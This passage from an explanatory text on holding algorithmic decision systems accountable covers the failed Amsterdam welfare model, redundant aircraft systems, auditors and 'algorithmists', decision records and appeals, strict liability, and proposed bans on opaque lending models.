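Results can also change once a model is in use. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes an explainable boosting machine with 15 attributes that the city built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The developers adjusted it after finding that it wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality. In a live trial, it was biased against other groups instead and did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. The developers had not found these problems beforehand, even though the model was readable and they had tested it carefully.

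Aircraft makers use another method for the electronics that have carried pilots' commands in some planes since the 1960s. According to Eurozine, they install two, three or even four versions of the critical systems, with software written by separate teams. If a plane has three versions and two produce the same result, it uses that result instead of the third's.

A bank could do the same with three lending models. If each were wrong in 10 percent of cases and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong in only 2.8 percent. But lending models learn from the same old records, so they share many mistakes. Comparing the models would be more useful for finding applicants like Marta, on whom equally accurate models may disagree, so that a person can review their files.

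### Auditors and "algorithmists"

In 2013 Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier proposed a new profession, the "algorithmist". External algorithmists would examine disputed decisions, and internal ones would monitor their own company's models, much as an ombudsman does. Oram (2013), in *Looking ahead to a world of data-dominated decisions*, welcomed both but reported an objection from Brigitte Piniewski, a doctor. She thought the job too big for one person, since an algorithmist would need to know statistics and also enough about a field such as physics or biology to recognise an absurd result.

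Oram added that people can't call in an expert about a decision they never hear of, such as a marketer's choice not to offer them a good deal. An auditor with regular access could find such cases. Internal algorithmists can see the data and the alternatives that developers rejected, but the company pays their salaries. External algorithmists are more independent but often see less. For example, researchers had to buy their own ads to check Facebook's explanations.

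Outsiders with the right data can find effects of a model that nobody could see by reading it. The Dutch agency for student grants chose whom to check for fraud based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. In 2024, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit used national statistics on students' origins and found that the agency had selected students with a non-European migration background more often. Origin wasn't among the criteria, so reading the criteria could at most have raised a suspicion. An audit like this can't settle how much inequality is acceptable in return for catching more fraud.

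### Records and appeals

Pasquale points out that a black box can also be a recording device, like the one in a plane. A bank can keep such a recorder even for a model it doesn't understand. For each decision, it would store the applicant's data, the model version, the score, the cut-off, and what the loan officer saw and did. An auditor could then rerun Marta's application exactly as it was. The bank in the salary example would need the same kind of record to prove that it had been deceived.

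A record of a decision shows what happened but not whether the decision was right, and it helps only people who can see it. When Dutch parents asked the tax authority for their files in 2019, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

An appeal can bring in facts the model never had, such as a case of mistaken identity. The reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision, time to look into it and some independence from the score, because people often accept a machine's wrong answer. The power to reverse a single decision may not be enough if the rule behind it stays in place. Dutch parents could go to court, but as long as judges upheld the "all or nothing" rule, even a parent who had proved nearly all her costs could lose.

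Appeals also give a biased estimate of how often a model is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and ten win, the bank can't conclude much about the other 950, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The bank would learn more by also reviewing a random sample. If reviewers reverse 20 of 200 randomly chosen refusals, about 100 of the 1,000 were probably wrong by the reviewers' standards.

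### Liability and bans

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it wasn't at fault. This answers much of Matthias's worry, because nobody has to claim that the company could have foreseen the mistake. It also gives the company a reason to test its models, though liability alone doesn't detect mistakes.

Lawsuits work poorly for small losses. If a faulty model costs 10,000 borrowers €300 each in extra interest, the total is €3 million, but hardly anyone will sue over €300, and most won't know they overpaid. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help someone whose only loss is an expensive loan.

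A government can also forbid opaque models for some uses. Pasquale suggests that banks that can't explain a loan decision to customers could lose some of their licences or state benefits. Such a ban makes most sense where tests can't reveal mistakes in time. But it would not have stopped SKAT's payments or the "all or nothing" rule, because anyone could understand both.

A ban also needs a test for which models to forbid. Rudin proposed banning a black box for certain important decisions if an interpretable model does equally well. A regulator can't easily know whether such a model exists, and a bank that prefers its black box has little reason to look. Her milder proposal would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so the bank would have to build a points table, or something like it, and publish the difference in accuracy.
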